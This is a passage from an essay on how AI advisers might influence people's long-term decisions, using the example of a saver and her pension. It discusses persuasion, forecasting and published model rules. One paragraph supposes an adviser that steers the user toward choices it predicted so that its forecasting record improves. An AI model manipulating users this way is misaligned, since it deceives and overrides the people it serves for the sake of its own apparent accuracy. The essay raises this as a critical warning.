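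The same power to persuade could serve almost any idea of the long term. A government could use it to win support for cutting pensions to reduce debt, and its opponents could use it to defend pensions as a promise to future retirees. In the election experiments, AI persuaded people in both directions. Persuasive AI makes whoever controls it more influential, whether or not they are right about the future.

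Equal access wouldn't fully solve this. Hackenburg and colleagues note that if both sides of a dispute use the same powerful models, the companies that build the models can still influence the result by deciding which positions the models can be used to argue for. But cheap persuasion could also help small charities and campaigns compete with richer opponents. People may partly protect themselves by distrusting an AI they think is partisan. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* found that this distrust made an AI less effective at correcting people's economic misconceptions. Distrust protects people only from bias they suspect, though, and it also makes accurate advice less persuasive.

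Alexander suggests that forecasting could give AI opinions a more neutral basis. An AI could reason in whatever way had produced the most accurate forecasts, instead of taking its views from the company that made it or a government that regulates it. This might settle how much money the saver will probably have at 67, but not how much a better kitchen now is worth to her. An adviser that uses its forecasting record to persuade her about the kitchen's worth is claiming authority it doesn't have.

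Harford adds a more sinister possibility, which he takes from the philosopher Carissa Véliz: the surest way to predict what someone will do is to make them do it. If the saver's adviser earns its reputation by predicting her choices accurately, it can improve its record by steering her toward the choices it predicted.

### What AI developers tell their models to do

AI companies now publish rules on how far their models should influence users. In 2024, OpenAI's first Model Spec, which described how its models should behave, included the rule "Don't try to change anyone's mind." *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, an essay from that year, objected that information ought to change people's minds. A reader replied that a model should still lean toward supporting decisions rather than persuading, for example by saying "if X is what you value then do Y." In 2025, OpenAI changed the rule to say that models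 should avoid "steering users with an agenda," as its *Sharing the latest Model Spec* put it.

The current version of OpenAI's Model Spec, from October 2026, lists support for human agency among its five main values. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) explains this as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the document warns against "a model that privately decides what someone 'really' wants." A model may point out that a user might later regret sending an angry email and help her think it over, but it shouldn't treat its guess about what she will decide as "a decision the user has already made."

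The saver's adviser should therefore tell her what she would lose, ask whether she has thought it through, and then do as she says. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, reports that most of OpenAI's rules for its models are defaults that users can change, and that a model may take a side when someone asks it to. So she could tell her adviser to argue with her whenever she tries to take money out of her pension. OpenAI admits that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the rules, so her adviser may not always follow them.

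Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, puts more emphasis on the user's future. Under it, Claude should consider her "long-term flourishing" as well as her immediate interests, and respect her right to make decisions about her own life. Claude may appeal to her emotions or self-interest when this is accurate and relevant, but it shouldn't use methods that "bypass someone's rational agency." Claude therefore has somewhat more room to argue, without being asked, that she should wait. It could remind her of any real worries she had about retirement, but not wear her down with more claims than she had time to check.

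Microsoft published a draft code of conduct in September 2026. According to THE Journal, it ranks human control above finishing a task and requires a model to fail at a task rather than work around its rules. These provisions deal with people's control over AI more than with AI's influence on people. They could still help the saver, since an adviser that treated her 30-day wait as a rule wouldn't look for a way around it.

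It is harder to say what any of these advisers should do if she tells it to cancel the wait. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples in OpenAI's document have obvious answers and so give little guidance on difficult cases. OpenAI's rules have normally let a user's later instruction replace an earlier one. If she wants a rule she can't cancel on impulse, she may have to set it up through her pension plan.

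### Taking part in the forecast

An adviser can also involve the saver in making the forecast. Harford argues that the process of forecasting is often valuable, as well as the final number, and compares asking an AI for a forecast to asking it for an essay. The essay may be excellent, but the person who asked for it has missed the thinking involved in drafting and redrafting. A good planning exercise brings experts and decision-makers together to think carefully about what might happen. The officials in the Hurricane Pam exercise got some of this benefit, since rescuers later used methods the officials had worked out there.

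There is some evidence that making forecasts changes how people think. Harford cites research by Barbara Mellers, Philip Tetlock and Hal Arkes, who found that people who take part in forecasting tournaments tend to become less politically polarized. He attributes this to the open mind that good forecasting requires. People in a tournament have to turn a slogan such as "this policy will be a disaster" into a probability, then find out whether they were right. But people who enjoy forecasting tournaments may be unusually willing to change their minds, and being more moderate isn't the same as being more patient.

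The saver's adviser could begin by asking her to guess what her $20,000 will be worth at 67, and how likely she is to replace the money within five years if she spends it now. Then it could show her its estimates and ask her to explain any large differences. If she guessed $40,000, she would discover the mistake herself instead of hearing a lecture about it. If she gave herself an 80 percent chance of replacing the money and the adviser gave her 20 percent, they could look at how much she had saved in the past five years. She might also know something that would change the adviser's forecast, such as a promotion she expects.

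This takes longer than reading a number, and few people would do it for every decision. It makes the most sense for large decisions that are hard to reverse, and for groups whose members must carry out the decision together. A town council that spent an evening estimating flood damage with an AI might understand the case for a sea wall better than one that received a finished report. Its members might also be readier to defend the wall if a later council wanted to spend the money on something else.
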